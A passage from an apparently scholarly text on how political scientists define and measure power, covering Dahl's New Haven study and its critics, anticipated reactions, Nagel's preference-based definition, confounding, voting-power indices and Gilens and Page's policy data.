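Most of these measures concern who held office, took part or voted. Such facts can suggest where to look for influence, but someone may attend every meeting without affecting any decision. Only the third measure, which became the most famous, deals directly with the results of particular decisions.

To apply the test, Dahl and his assistants reconstructed each decision. They credited a person with a success for proposing the option that prevailed or for vetoing someone else's proposal, and with a defeat for making a proposal that others turned down. They ranked the person with the largest share of the successes in an area as the most influential there.

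Mayor Richard Lee and his development administrator, Edward Logue, accounted for more than half of the successes in redevelopment between 1950 and 1958. Some two dozen other people and agencies shared the rest. In education, Dahl could trace 27 successful initiatives or vetoes to a particular source, and more than half came from Lee or officials allied with him. Party organizers such as the Democratic leader John Golden were prominent in nominations but much less so elsewhere.

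The finding people remember is that the leaders mostly differed from one area to the next. Lee is a large exception. Dahl placed him at the center of a "grand coalition of coalitions" that formed after he became mayor, although the two parties kept fighting over elections. Before 1953 the areas had been closer to independent. A mayor with influence over both schools and redevelopment is still very different from a hidden elite, because he holds a public office and voters can remove him.

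A person's share of the successes also depends on how often he tries. Suppose an area has 25 successes. An official who won on ten of his 20 proposals has 40 percent of the successes, and a citizen who won on all four of his has 16 percent. The official ranks higher, although the citizen never lost. This ranking may be right for judging who shaped most of the city's policy, but it does not show who was harder to refuse.

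Dahl did not think the numbers were precise. He said they measured direct influence, and he described a distribution in which a tiny group of leaders had a great deal of it and most people had very little. He thought most citizens also had a moderate amount of indirect influence because elected leaders kept voters' real or imagined preferences in mind, but a list of successful proposals would not show this influence.

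Dahl rejected the hypothesis that the Economic Notables ruled covertly, partly because of these results and partly because he had found no sign of such a group. None of the fifty prominent citizens he interviewed had hinted at one, and several years of research had produced no clue. He added that scholars had found it fairly easy to uncover the supposed covert elites of other cities, so a completely hidden one in New Haven was improbable. The interviews are real evidence, but the comparison with other cities is weaker, because an elite that hid successfully would not have appeared in the studies of those cities.

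### Successes that nobody opposed

Dahl's 1958 test depends on disagreement, but he also counted proposals that succeeded without opposition. In the book's appendix on methods, he treats three results as roughly equal: the participants adopt a proposal despite opposition, they reject a proposal, or they adopt one that nobody opposes.

The scores can therefore mislead. An official who puts forward ten popular proposals is credited with ten successes, while a rival who wins four hard contests is credited with only four. But if a colleague would have made each of those ten proposals the following week, the official may have had almost no effect on what the city did, and so almost no power under the 1957 definition.

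Leaving out the unopposed successes would create a different error, because influence can also produce a lack of opposition. Lee had set up a Citizens Action Commission of business and civic leaders, which did not object to his redevelopment proposals. Some critics inferred that he proposed only what businessmen would accept. Wolfinger replied that Lee had won the members over, and that by the early 1960s people in New Haven tended to see the commission as under the mayor's control. The commission would have voted the same way under either explanation.

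The count therefore differs from the 1958 test, which measures how often a named group wins when others want something else. The count records who started or stopped a proposal, even if nobody opposed them. If Mayor Lee and the businessmen both wanted to rebuild downtown, his many successes there could show that he took the lead, but not that he would have won if they had opposed him.

*Power in New Haven* (1972), a reassessment of the book, criticizes how Dahl counted both successful proposals and vetoes. Dahl never defined a veto, and the natural counterpart to starting a successful proposal would be starting successful opposition to one. Starting a proposal may also require very little power. The British member of Parliament Sidney Silverman introduced a bill to abolish hanging that was heading for failure until the government rearranged the order of business so that it would pass. Dahl's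 rule would credit Silverman with a success. Introducing the bill was certainly important, but it would probably have failed without the government's help.

### Changed behavior, different wishes and a contest on record

Readers of this literature often confuse three things that can occur separately: a change in B's behavior because of A, a difference between the results A and B want, and a recorded contest in which each side has left evidence of what it wanted. Dahl's 1957 definition requires the first. Baldwin points out in *Misinterpreting Dahl on power* (2015) that Dahl's concept implies nothing about B's preferences, so B need not have wanted the opposite of what A wanted.

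An invented case shows how they come apart. A mayor wants a new road, and four aldermen, members of the city's legislature, vote for it:

| The alderman | Changed behavior | Different preferences | Recorded contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| attacks the road in the newspaper, then votes for it because the mayor promises his ward a school | yes | yes | yes |
| dislikes the road but tells nobody, and votes for it because of the same promise | yes | yes | no |
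| has no opinion, and would have stayed home if the mayor had not asked for his vote | yes | no | no |
| attacks the road in the newspaper, but had already decided to vote for it to please his party | no | yes | yes |

The mayor has power over the first three. An investigator who studies only recorded contests will find the first, miss the second and third, and probably count the fourth by mistake.

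Differences in preference can also go unrecorded when the supposedly powerful side loses. Wolfinger describes a study of Seattle in which the sociologist Delbert Miller used reputations to identify a "power structure" of big businessmen. The most important issue during his research was a proposed right-to-work law, which would have restricted agreements requiring workers to join or pay a union. Most of the leading businessmen favored the law but were afraid to support it in public, and it failed. Such a defeat is evidence against the existence of a ruling elite, but a list of the law's public supporters would have left out most of these businessmen.

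Conflict is still the most useful evidence in an ordinary record, because a stated objection suggests what B would otherwise have done. If an alderman tells a reporter on Monday that he will vote against the road, meets the mayor on Tuesday and votes for the road on Wednesday, his Monday statement is a reason to think he would otherwise have voted no. The record contains no such reason for an alderman who favored the road all along, so his vote is equally consistent with the mayor having a great deal of influence over him or none.

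But someone may not act on the preference he states. He may dislike the road and still expect to vote for it out of party loyalty, or announce his opposition mainly to get something in return for dropping it. He may also change his mind, as some members of the House evidently did after the whip counts.

The error can be large. Suppose that on 100 comparable occasions an alderman is on record against something the mayor wants, and he votes for it 70 times after talking to the mayor. If his recorded opposition perfectly predicted how he would have voted without that talk, Dahl's M is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. If he would have voted for it 30 times anyway, M is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The record of his objections and votes is the same in both cases.

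Influence can be hidden as well as exaggerated. An alderman who publicly supported the road might have backed out if the mayor had not phoned him. Because he went on to vote for it, an investigator looking for conflict would have no reason to examine his vote.

### Which idea of power the critics attacked

Critics of *Who Governs?* mostly criticized its count of successes. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1962) argued that this count misses the power to keep a proposal from being considered, and Lukes (1974) added the power to shape what people want. Later writers commonly described Dahl's idea of power as "one-dimensional" because it seemed to cover only open conflict over decisions.

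Baldwin thinks this description confuses a measure with a concept. Dahl had explicitly named the 1957 article as the conceptual basis of the book, but Bachrach and Baratz never cited it. They concentrated on one of the book's six operational measures, the ability to initiate or veto proposals, and both they and Lukes ignored the other five. In Baldwin's view, the debate was primarily about methods, and to the extent that it involved an abstract concept, that concept was democracy.

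In his 2015 reply, Lukes accepted that the 1957 concept is broad enough to cover the kinds of power that he and the earlier critics had described, but denied that it had guided the research in New Haven. He argued that a concept of power should guide a researcher's questions, and that since the 1957 definition had not done so, the critics were right to reconstruct the narrower concept Dahl had worked with.

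Baldwin replies that this asks too much of a definition. Researchers get their questions from many sources, including curiosity and a wish to change the world, and a definition only has to identify what they are talking about. He adds that the narrowness critics complain about comes partly from their own reconstruction of the concept.

Baldwin seems to be right about the concept. The 1957 definition doesn't mention a contest, and even the book's measure is broader than the usual summary of it, since it counts proposals that nobody opposed. But Lukes has a point about the findings. Anyone who wants to know whether businessmen ruled New Haven has to rely on what Dahl measured, and a broader definition in an earlier article cannot supply observations he did not make. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Baldwin and Lukes suggest, because Dahl had wanted the formal definition to serve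 as a standard for finding faults in working measures, and the critics had found faults in his.

### Domhoff returns to New Haven

Domhoff's objection is more practical. He counts four common indicators of power: who benefits, who holds the important positions, who wins in decisions, and who has a reputation for power among well-placed observers. All of them have defects, and he thinks "who wins" may have the most. Researchers usually lack the information to reconstruct a decision during it or soon afterwards, and politicians, who have to keep various supporters happy, claim credit for some results and obscure their part in others. He argues that researchers can seldom use this indicator with confidence unless they have archives or later revelations. He prefers to combine all four and see where they agree.

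Dahl's followers replied that some people may be rich because of accidents or events abroad, and some officeholders may be figureheads, so neither wealth nor position establishes who made a difference. Domhoff considers such doubts unreasonable when the rich are so far ahead and business leaders have filled so many cabinet posts. Agreement among several flawed indicators is better evidence than any one of them, provided they do not all err in the same direction. But none of the four indicators measures what would otherwise have happened, so their agreement cannot settle that part of Dahl's question.

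Studying decisions does not always lead researchers to Dahl's conclusion that power is dispersed. The political scientist Clarence Stone went back to Atlanta in the 1970s and 1980s and used several methods, including the study of decisions. By Domhoff's account, Stone's results basically vindicated Hunter.

For *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Domhoff used archives that Dahl had not used or could not have seen, and the transcripts of Dahl's interviews, which Dahl shared with him. Part of the dispute concerns who counts as a member of the supposed elite. Dahl had listed 231 Social Notables, from families that attended a debutante ball in any of three years, and 238 Economic Notables, who were mainly heads of large firms, big property owners and bank directors. Only 24 people were on both lists, about a tenth of the Economic Notables, so Dahl concluded that business and high society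 were largely separate.

Domhoff instead defined the upper class by membership in any of three social clubs, and the business community by shared directors among the larger firms and their ties to the main law firms. Of the 319 local directors and law partners in this network, 56 percent belonged to at least one of the clubs. Whether the city has a divided elite or a fairly cohesive one therefore depends on how the investigator applies the first condition of the 1958 test. In Dahl's terms, cohesion is still only potential for control. Members of the same clubs may find it easier to agree on a policy, but the membership lists are not evidence that they got one adopted.

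Harold Grabino, who worked for the city's Redevelopment Agency, came closer to making a claim about power when he told one of Dahl's assistants that nothing got done in New Haven without the approval of the First New Haven National Bank. The assistant noted that this sounded like a quotation from Hunter. Grabino's statement is about what would otherwise happen, as Dahl's definition requires, and he was in a position to know something about it. But when the assistant pressed him for a reason, he first suggested the bank's control of investment money, then withdrew that and pointed to the people on its board. Both are resources rather than cases in which the bank stopped something or forced it through.

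Dahl's count credits most redevelopment initiatives to Lee, who first won election in 1953, and to Logue. Domhoff's best evidence is that the planning began earlier. In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven: More Details*, he traces it back to 1941, when business leaders working through the Chamber of Commerce pressed for a citywide plan. The City Plan Commission, whose chairman was a telephone company executive, hired the planner Maurice Rotival, then a visiting professor at Yale. His team's reports, the second of which appeared in 1943, contained important parts of what the city later built, including new roads into downtown.

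This is the mistake in Dahl's 1957 example of the company president and the head of sales. An investigator who starts the record with Lee will find that Lee initiated a great deal. Still, the city did not clear Oak Street until 1955 to 1957, more than a decade after Rotival's second report, so the plan alone was evidently not enough. Perhaps the businessmen supplied the ideas and Lee made them happen, in which case a single credit for "initiating" redevelopment does not distinguish between their contributions.

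Contests are also hard to find in the early planning. According to Domhoff, no other group in the community showed as much interest as business leaders did, so there are few opponents whose defeat would count under the 1958 test. The closest to an opponent was the mayor in 1941, who worried about the cost and was at first reluctant to pay for a plan. He gave way, and the commission hired Rotival.

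## Power that prevents a contest, 1937 to 1976

The New Haven study counted proposals and vetoes. If an official dropped a plan because he expected voters to punish him for it, there was no proposal or veto to count, so the results left out the voters' influence on him. Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, had described this kind of influence twenty years before Dahl published his definition. Dahl did not revise the definition to include it until 1976.

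### The Foreign Office and the British public

Friedrich (1937), in *Constitutional Government and Politics*, thought influence was hard to observe because it mostly changes people's conduct without any outward sign. The person being influenced anticipates the other party's reaction and acts accordingly. He wrote that parliament's influence on a government leaves as little trace as a courtesan's influence on a king.

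Friedrich's main example was a remark by Sir Eyre Crowe, a permanent official of the British Foreign Office. When someone asked him in private how much public opinion affected foreign policy, Crowe replied that it had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. This suggests that the public hardly mattered. Friedrich thought Crowe had forgotten that the officials considered almost every day how the public or Parliament would react to a measure. They seldom had to reverse course because they usually predicted these reactions correctly.

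A graver case arose before the First World War, when Lord Grey hesitated to make Britain's position clear. Grey believed the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that it would fight Germany on the side of France and Russia. Crowe bitterly opposed the delay, and the French statesman Raymond Poincaré was among those who considered it a major cause of the war. In Friedrich's view, the Liberal public had influenced policy with fatal results without having to do anything.

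Friedrich called his conclusion the rule of anticipated reactions. He worded it as a rule about evidence: if an observer can trace the reversal of a decision to a particular person or group, that person or group probably has influence throughout the same political setting. Friedrich took Venezuela, which Crowe had treated as an exception, as a sign of what officials were avoiding the rest of the time.

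The inference is reasonable but loose. A single reversal over Venezuela does not show how many other decisions the officials adjusted, or on which subjects. The public may have cared about Venezuela but very little about, say, a commercial treaty with Portugal. The absence of reversals is even less informative, because officials will have none if they can safely ignore the public or if they always predict its reaction correctly. Friedrich later gave the idea a chapter of its own in *Man and His Government* (1963).

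### Influence hidden in the baseline

Anticipated reactions upset Dahl's measure, M, because B may adjust even on the days when A does nothing.

Suppose the Foreign Office avoids an unpopular kind of treaty 97 percent of the time when the public protests and 95 percent of the time when the public is quiet. M is then 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02, so the public seems to have almost no power. But suppose officials with no reason to fear a protest would avoid such treaties only 30 percent of the time. Most of the office's caution is then due to the public. M does not include this influence because the formula uses the 95 percent as the rate at which the office would avoid such treaties without the public's influence.

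Jack Nagel (1968), a student of Dahl's, argued in *Some questions about the concept of power* that Dahl had excluded influence through anticipated reactions and through the manipulation of information by requiring a positive act from A and a demonstrable connection between A and B. Dahl had described the base of a President's power, which includes the constitutional veto, as inert until he uses it. But if legislators abandon a bill because they expect a veto, the base has had an effect without being used.

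### What Simon and March did with the rule

Herbert Simon had taken up the problem in *Notes on the Observation and Measurement of Political Power* (1953). He treated influence as a causal relation with a direction, but anticipation makes the direction hard to establish from the order of events, because B adjusts first and the reaction B feared may never come.

Simon proposed looking for situations in which people's expectations are wrong. As long as everyone predicts correctly, nobody provokes a sanction and an observer sees only agreement. When something disturbs the arrangement, people take time to adjust their expectations, and in the meantime they make mistakes that expose the influence.

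For example, a new governor might dislike road building. In his first year, the legislature passes five road bills, as it did every year under his predecessor, and he vetoes all five. In his second year, it passes none. An observer who saw only the second year would see no disagreement over roads, but one who had watched both years would have good reason to think that the governor's opposition was keeping road bills off the agenda.

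March also referred to Friedrich's rule in his 1955 article, and his footnotes raise two complications. In one, a President makes an announcement and a Congressman responds. March set aside, for the moment, the possibility that the Congressman's earlier activities had prompted the announcement. If they had, influence would run from the Congressman to the President and back, and an observer who started with the announcement would miss the Congressman's influence on the President.

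March also suggested that researchers may need to separate influence over which alternatives people propose from influence over the choice among them. Friedrich's cases require this distinction. A president might have little success in defeating bills that reach a vote and still greatly influence which bills get that far.

### Eighty bills that nobody introduces

Suppose a legislature wants to pass 100 bills and the president opposes all of them. Legislators never introduce 80 of the bills because they are certain that he would veto them and that they could not override the veto. They introduce the other 20 and win on 15, either because the president gives way or because they have enough votes to override his veto. The president wins on the remaining five.

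Only 15 of the 100 bills the legislature wanted became law. The president got his way on the other 85, and on 80 of those he did not have to use his veto. But an investigator with the legislative record finds only the 20 contests. The legislature won 15 of these, or 75 percent, so it looks stronger than the president.

Dahl's test for a ruling elite called for a fair sample of decisions on which preferences differ. Here the two sides differ on all 100 bills, but only 20 lead to a recorded decision, and the legislators chose those 20 partly by judging where they could win. The president's strength therefore helps determine which contests are recorded, and the investigator wants to use those same contests to measure his strength.

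The distortion can be of almost any size. In the table below, the president and the fate of the 100 bills are the same in every row, and only the legislators' willingness to introduce a losing bill changes:

| What the legislators introduce | Bills introduced | Bills they win | Their success rate | Bills that do not become law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, to embarrass the president | 100 | 15 | 15% | 85 |
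| Bills with some chance | 20 | 15 | 75% | 85 |
| Only bills they are sure to win | 15 | 15 | 100% | 85 |

Legislators who could predict the president perfectly, and who cared only about passing laws, would win every contest they entered, whether the president was strong enough to stop 85 bills or only five. Dahl's chameleon in the Senate earned a perfect score in much the same way, by adapting to a result he had foreseen.

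Collecting more records of the same kind would not help. Ten sessions like the one in the middle row would give the investigator 200 contests and 150 legislative victories, which is a more precise estimate of the same misleading 75 percent. The records would still omit the bills that legislators never introduced. To count those bills, the investigator has to learn what the legislators wanted and why they held back, and voting records don't include either.

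### Nagel puts preferences in the place of acts

In *The descriptive analysis of power* (1975), Nagel instead defined power as an actual or potential causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome. The actor may bring about the outcome by giving an order, making a threat or doing nothing, as long as his preferences affect it.

Nagel represented such relations with path diagrams, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect and can carry a number for the strength of that effect. For the president and the legislature, a simple diagram would have two paths:

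president's preference → veto → bill fails

president's preference → legislators' expectation of a veto → no bill

Only the upper path contains an act by the president, so Dahl's 1957 measure can detect that path but not the lower one. Under Nagel's definition, both paths are part of the president's power, and an investigator would add their effects together.

The calculation requires some cases in which the president's preference is different. Suppose the legislature wants a second set of 100 bills just as much, and this set differs from the first only in that the president does not object to it. Legislators pass 90 of these bills and never get around to introducing the other ten.

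| | President opposes | President does not mind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never introduced | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Introduced but defeated | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Become law | 15 | 90 | −75 |

The president's opposition keeps 75 of every 100 bills from becoming law. Seventy are lost because legislators anticipate his opposition, and five are openly defeated. He got his way on 85 bills, but about ten of the bills he opposed would presumably have failed for lack of time anyway. Nagel's definition still contains Dahl's "otherwise," although the word now refers to what would have happened if A had wanted something else.

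The man on the street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right still has no power under Nagel's definition, since they would keep right whatever he wanted. A pedestrian who absent-mindedly steps into the road makes a driver brake who would not otherwise have braked, so he seems to have power under Dahl's 1957 wording. Under Nagel's definition he does not, because he wanted nothing from the driver and so no preference of his caused the braking.

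Dahl took up the idea in 1976, in the third edition of his textbook *Modern Political Analysis*. According to Baldwin, he now defined influence so that A's preferences lead to the change in B's behavior, and he explained that he was responding to Nagel's book. Dahl thought the new definition was better mainly because it made it easier to take account of Friedrich's rule. Baldwin considers this the only fundamental change to the definition across the textbook's six editions, published between 1963 and 2003.

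Lukes saw the revisions as a sign that Dahl found his early definition too broad. But the reason Dahl gave for the 1976 change was that he wanted to include cases the old definition handled badly. Lukes is still partly right about the effect. A definition based on preferences is wider than the 1957 definition because it includes the silent president, but it is also narrower because it excludes the absent-minded pedestrian.

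### Wants that nobody expressed and beliefs that were wrong

The repair requires a researcher to find out what A wanted, which is harder to observe than what A did, and to do so using evidence other than the outcome. It would be circular to reason that the president must have opposed a bill because nobody introduced it, and then to count the missing bill as proof of his power. With that method, everything that fails to happen would confirm the power of whoever the investigator had in mind.

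Independent evidence of preferences is often poor. A president may threaten a veto to please his supporters even though he is willing to sign the bill. He may have no opinion on a bill that nobody has drafted. The legislators' wishes need evidence too. The example stipulates exactly 80 bills that the legislature would like to pass but has not introduced, but there is no natural list of such bills for a real legislature.

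B's beliefs about A are a separate difficulty. According to Samuel and Zelditch's *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power* (1986), Nagel used subjective expected utility theory to explain Friedrich's rule. In this theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible result of an option by the probability he assigns to it, adds up the products, and chooses the option with the highest total. B therefore responds to what he expects A to do, which may differ from what A would actually do.

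Suppose a legislator values a new law at 100 points, and the effort of promoting the bill costs her 20 points whether or not it passes. If she thinks the chance of a successful veto is *q*, introducing the bill is worth

100 × (1 − *q*) − 20

and not introducing it is worth 0. She goes ahead only if *q* is below 0.8. If she puts the chance of a veto at 0.9, introducing the bill is worth −10 and she drops it. The true chance might be only 0.5, in which case the bill was worth 30 points on average and she gave it up by mistake.

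Whether the president had power over her depends on where her mistake came from. If she knew that he disliked the bill and only overestimated his determination, his preference still helped cause her decision, and it seems right to call that power. If a rumor had convinced her that he disliked a bill he favored, his preference didn't help cause her decision, because she was responding to one he didn't hold.

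Mistakes of the latter kind are easy to make. Samuel and Zelditch list four sources of expectations about another person's power: direct experience, reports from third parties, experience with similar people, and traditions learned from others. Only direct experience requires dealing with that person. Legislators who assume that a new president will veto whatever the last one vetoed may be deferring to the last president's preferences instead of the new one's.

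This problem affects the indirect influence that Dahl had attributed to New Haven's citizens, which rested partly on preferences that officials only imagined the citizens had. Under the 1976 definition, that part should not count as the citizens' influence, because the citizens never had those preferences.

Leaders sometimes create even the real preferences to which they respond, an ambiguity in Dahl's argument that Walker (1966) noted in *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy*. Theorists of Dahl's school assumed that rival leaders would prevent any one group from manipulating the public. If that assumption is wrong, a mayor can persuade voters to want a new stadium and then build it because they want it. The voters' preference helps cause the stadium to be built, but the mayor's preference caused theirs, much as March's Congressman might have induced the announcement to which he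 responded.

### The demand for evidence

In *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968), Merelman answered Bachrach and Baratz on behalf of the researchers who had insisted on studying actual behavior. The claim that an elite is so feared that nobody challenges it can be as hard to disprove as the claims about hidden rulers that Dahl had objected to in 1958.

Merelman did not deny that people anticipate reactions, but he held that past and present demonstrations of power are the least fallible guide to what they anticipate. On this view, an investigator who says that legislators fear a veto should be able to cite some vetoes. Merelman also doubted that an elite could avoid open conflict forever. Even the insular and homogeneous elite of Springdale, a small town that the sociologists Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman had studied, could not always maintain a consensus. Politically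 active people also tend to be more ideological than their followers, which gives them a reason to force issues into the open.

This is a fair demand, but demonstrations may be scarcest where power is most secure. Samuel and Zelditch start from what they call an intuition, that threats and penalties become rarer as a power relation becomes stable. If they are right, a president whose vetoes everyone remembers from ten years ago could have more influence than one who had to veto three bills last month. By Merelman's guide, the second president would probably rank higher. A lack of demonstrations should therefore not count as refuting a claim of silent influence, but whoever makes the claim still needs other evidence.

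A change of officeholder can provide evidence. Suppose the president leaves, his successor has no objection to the 80 missing bills, and legislators introduce 60 of them within a year. That is strong evidence that the old president's opposition had been holding them back, but it is not conclusive, because the same election may have brought in a more energetic legislature. The investigator can check by looking at bills that neither president opposed. If legislators introduce many more of those as well, some of the increase has a cause other than the veto.

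Misjudged vetoes are useful for the reason Simon gave. When legislators pass a bill expecting the president to sign it and he vetoes it, the record contains a reaction they failed to anticipate. If they then abandon several similar bills, the investigator can see the adjustment too. But such mistakes occur mostly with bills whose prospects were uncertain, and may reveal little about the ones everybody considered hopeless. When legislators mistakenly drop a bill that the president would have signed, they usually leave no public trace of the error.

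Researchers can sometimes choose the disagreements themselves. March describes a method that Fred Strodtbeck had used with husbands and wives. The researcher gives two people a series of questions with two possible answers and asks them to settle on a joint answer wherever they differ. The share of these disagreements that each person wins is an index of influence. The couple cannot keep a difference out of the sample by avoiding the subject, as legislators can by avoiding a bill. March adds that the index treats every decision as equally important and that it would be difficult to persuade a president and a legislature to take part.

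For most political cases, the best evidence is probably in private records, such as a draft bill, a letter from its sponsor, or a memorandum advising her to drop the bill because the president is sure to veto it. These records can show what each side wanted and what B expected before anything happened in public. Minutes of the daily deliberations that Crowe overlooked would have tested the British public's influence better than his count of reversals did. Private records still require some suspicion, because a party leader who dislikes a popular bill may prefer to use the threat of a veto as an excuse and tell the bill's supporters that the president would never sign it.

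## Separating influence from luck, selection and joint causes

Private records can fill many of the gaps in public ones. But even with a complete record of A's actions and B's responses, an investigator who calculated Dahl's measure, M, could be badly wrong about A's power, because A may tend to act on just those occasions when B would have responded anyway.

Because Dahl avoided the question of whether power is a kind of cause, a positive M means only that the act and the response tend to occur together, which can happen for several reasons.

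### A president who backs popular bills

Suppose Congress considers 100 popular bills and 100 unpopular ones. It passes 80 percent of the popular bills and 20 percent of the unpopular ones, whatever the president does. The president likes to be on the winning side, so he makes television appeals for 90 of the popular bills and only 10 of the unpopular ones.

| | Popular bills | Unpopular bills | All bills |
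|---|---|---|---|
| President appeals | 72 of 90 pass (80%) | 2 of 10 pass (20%) | 74 of 100 pass (74%) |
| President does not appeal | 8 of 10 pass (80%) | 18 of 90 pass (20%) | 26 of 100 pass (26%) |

The president's M is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, but he has no influence. Popularity affects both his decision to appeal and the vote in Congress, which statisticians call confounding. The example also meets Dahl's other two conditions, since the appeals come before the votes and the broadcasts connect the president with Congress.

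In his examples, Dahl ruled this out by assuming that nothing else relevant had changed. Under that assumption, M does measure influence. But the assumption is not part of the formula, and a researcher studying real votes needs a reason to believe it.

The most reliable remedy is to set A's action independently of the circumstances. If the president tossed a coin to decide whether to appeal for each bill, he would appeal for about 50 popular bills and 50 unpopular ones. Congress would pass 40 of the popular bills and 10 of the unpopular ones, or 50 in all. It would also pass 50 of the 100 bills he did not appeal for, so M would be 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. If each appeal really added 10 percentage points to a bill's chances, Congress would pass 60 of the bills he appealed for and 50 of the others, and M would correctly be 0.10.

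Presidents do not choose at random which bills to support, so the investigator can instead compare bills of equal popularity, as in the first two columns of the table, where the appeals make no difference. This works here because popularity is the only confounding factor and the investigator knows which bills are popular. If the president also relied on private advice about which bills already had the votes, some of the false appearance of influence would remain even among equally popular bills.

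Confounding can also hide real influence. Suppose each appeal raises a bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points, but the president appeals mostly for unpopular bills, choosing 90 of them and ten popular ones. Congress passes nine of the popular bills and 27 of the unpopular ones, or 36 in all. Without an appeal, it passes 72 of the other 90 popular bills and two of the other ten unpopular ones, or 74 in all. M is 0.36 − 0.74 = −0.38. In Dahl's terms, the president seems to have negative power, even though each appeal made a bill more likely to pass.

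### Power over people and power over results

Some decisions have no obvious A and B. Riker compared five formal definitions of power and found that some, including Dahl's, measure power over other people, while others measure control over results. A definition by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik measures control over the result of a vote. They imagine the voters joining the winning side one at a time, in every possible order. The voter who completes the majority is pivotal, and a voter's power is the share of orders in which he is pivotal.

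Riker's example has three people with an equal chance to affect the result and no chance to affect one another. Suppose they decide by majority vote. They can vote in six possible orders, and whoever votes second completes the majority. Each voter comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a power of 1/3. By Dahl's measure, each has zero power over the others, because nobody changes how anyone else votes.

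These zeros result from treating another voter as B. In the Senate study, Dahl treated the whole Senate as B, and one can do the same with this committee. If the other two members each vote yes half the time, independently, the committee votes yes with probability 3/4 when the remaining member votes yes and 1/4 when he votes no. His M over the committee is therefore 0.5. Dahl's formula can thus measure control over results, although the three members' scores add up to 1.5 and so cannot be shares of a whole.

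Riker traced the disagreement about power to a disagreement about cause. In everyday speech, a cause is often a recipe for producing an effect. Heat makes iron glow, so anyone who wants glowing iron should heat it. Riker associated this idea of cause with power over people. Scientists often want a more complete statement of all the conditions that are necessary and together sufficient for an event, which he associated with power over results.

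Riker's main complaint about causal recipes was that they take everything else as given. People say that a monopolist raised the price by restricting supply, even though demand may also have changed. The problem can be serious, as when a president who backs popular bills gets credit for their passage. Riker first wanted to banish the word "power" altogether. He settled for asking that each definition specify its theory of cause, and he recommended moving toward definitions based on results.

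The recommendation seems stronger than the complaint requires. Riker accepted that someone who asks how a President can control Congress wants a recipe. If a coin toss decided whether the President made an appeal, the other influences on the vote would be about the same with and without one. Comparing the votes would then show whether the recipe works, without a full explanation of every vote.

### Two leaders when one is enough

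Even with a perfect experiment, M is hard to interpret when several people act together. Suppose a bill passes if either of two party leaders, Adams and Baker, endorses it, and fails if neither does. Both endorse it and it passes. It would still have passed without Adams's endorsement, so her M is 1 − 1 = 0. Baker's M is 0 for the same reason. But the bill would have failed if neither leader had endorsed it, so their joint M is 1.

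The opposite happens if the bill needs both endorsements. Adams and Baker each have an M of 1, given the other's endorsement. Their individual scores add up to 2, although the pair still scores 1. Individual scores therefore cannot simply be added to find a group's power, or subtracted from the group's score to find what one member contributed.

One reply is to test groups as well as individuals, which Dahl's definition allows because an actor can be a group. But a group consisting of Adams, Baker and a doorkeeper would also have an M of 1. The investigator must therefore find the smallest group whose inaction would have changed the result. This group includes only Adams and Baker, but identifying it does not show how much each contributed.

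Another reply is to ask whether an actor was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the result. Adams's endorsement was enough by itself, so it is a necessary part of the set that contains only her endorsement, and she counts as a cause. Baker counts too. The doorkeeper doesn't, because any sufficient set that includes him would still be enough without him. Lawyers face a similar case when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. Few people would excuse both arsonists because neither made a difference.

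Riker applied this idea to voting bodies by counting how often each voter belongs to a winning coalition. In his example, three voters have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a majority wins. His figures match a count in which voters join one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, until the coalition has a majority. The voter with 50 votes belongs to all six of the resulting coalitions and the others belong to four each, which makes 14 memberships.

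Two of these coalitions contain all three voters and would still have a majority if either the voter with 49 votes or the voter with 1 vote left. A stricter count would include only the two coalitions that need every member, each consisting of the voter with 50 votes and one of the others.

| Votes held | Shapley and Shubik | Riker's count | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2/3 | 3/7 | 1/2 |
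| 49 | 1/6 | 2/7 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 2/7 | 1/4 |

All three methods give the voter with 49 votes the same power as the voter with one vote, because either can form a majority with the largest voter and neither can win without her. The methods give different answers for how much more power the largest voter has, and the voting rule doesn't determine which answer is correct.

The choice between M and one of these counts depends on the purpose. A lobbyist who already has Baker's endorsement gains nothing by persuading Adams, so M = 0 is the right guide for him. A voter deciding whom to blame for the bill has good reason to blame both leaders.

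### Getting what one wants without trying

In *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980), the political philosopher Brian Barry separated power from success. He defined "luck" as the chance that someone gets what he wants without trying, "decisiveness" as the amount that trying adds to this chance, and "success" as the sum of the two.

Suppose a city council decides many questions that matter to hotel owners and to a tenants' union:

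| | Gets its way without trying (luck) | Gets its way when it tries (success) | Difference (decisiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel owners | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| Tenants' union | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

The hotel owners get their way almost twice as often as the union, but the union's efforts make six times as much difference. The owners would therefore rank first on a record of who won, but the union would rank first on Dahl's M. M is close to Barry's decisiveness when A is trying to get what he wants.

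Barry thought of power as an ability to get results against resistance, so he did not simply equate it with decisiveness. The hotel owners' low decisiveness shows that they made little difference, but not that they were weak. Their effect may be small only because the council already agrees with them. If a hostile council took office, they might be very good at changing its mind.

### A test on 1,779 policy questions

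Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) tried to distinguish influence from this kind of luck in US federal policy. Earlier research had found that federal policy often matches what the average citizen wants. Gilens and Page suspected that it did so largely because richer citizens and organized interests wanted the same things.

Their data covered 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favored a proposed policy change. Gilens had estimated support for each proposal among middle-income people (the 50th percentile) and affluent people (the 90th percentile). He had also recorded the positions of major interest groups and whether the government adopted the change within four years. Because the proposals came from polls, they include some that Congress never voted on. This avoids part of the problem of studying only contests that somebody chose to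 start.

Gilens and Page used regression, a statistical method that estimates how adoption varies with one group's support while holding the other groups' positions fixed. In effect this is Nagel's idea of power, with preferences in place of acts. Bashir (2015) reprints their main coefficients:

| | Considered alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
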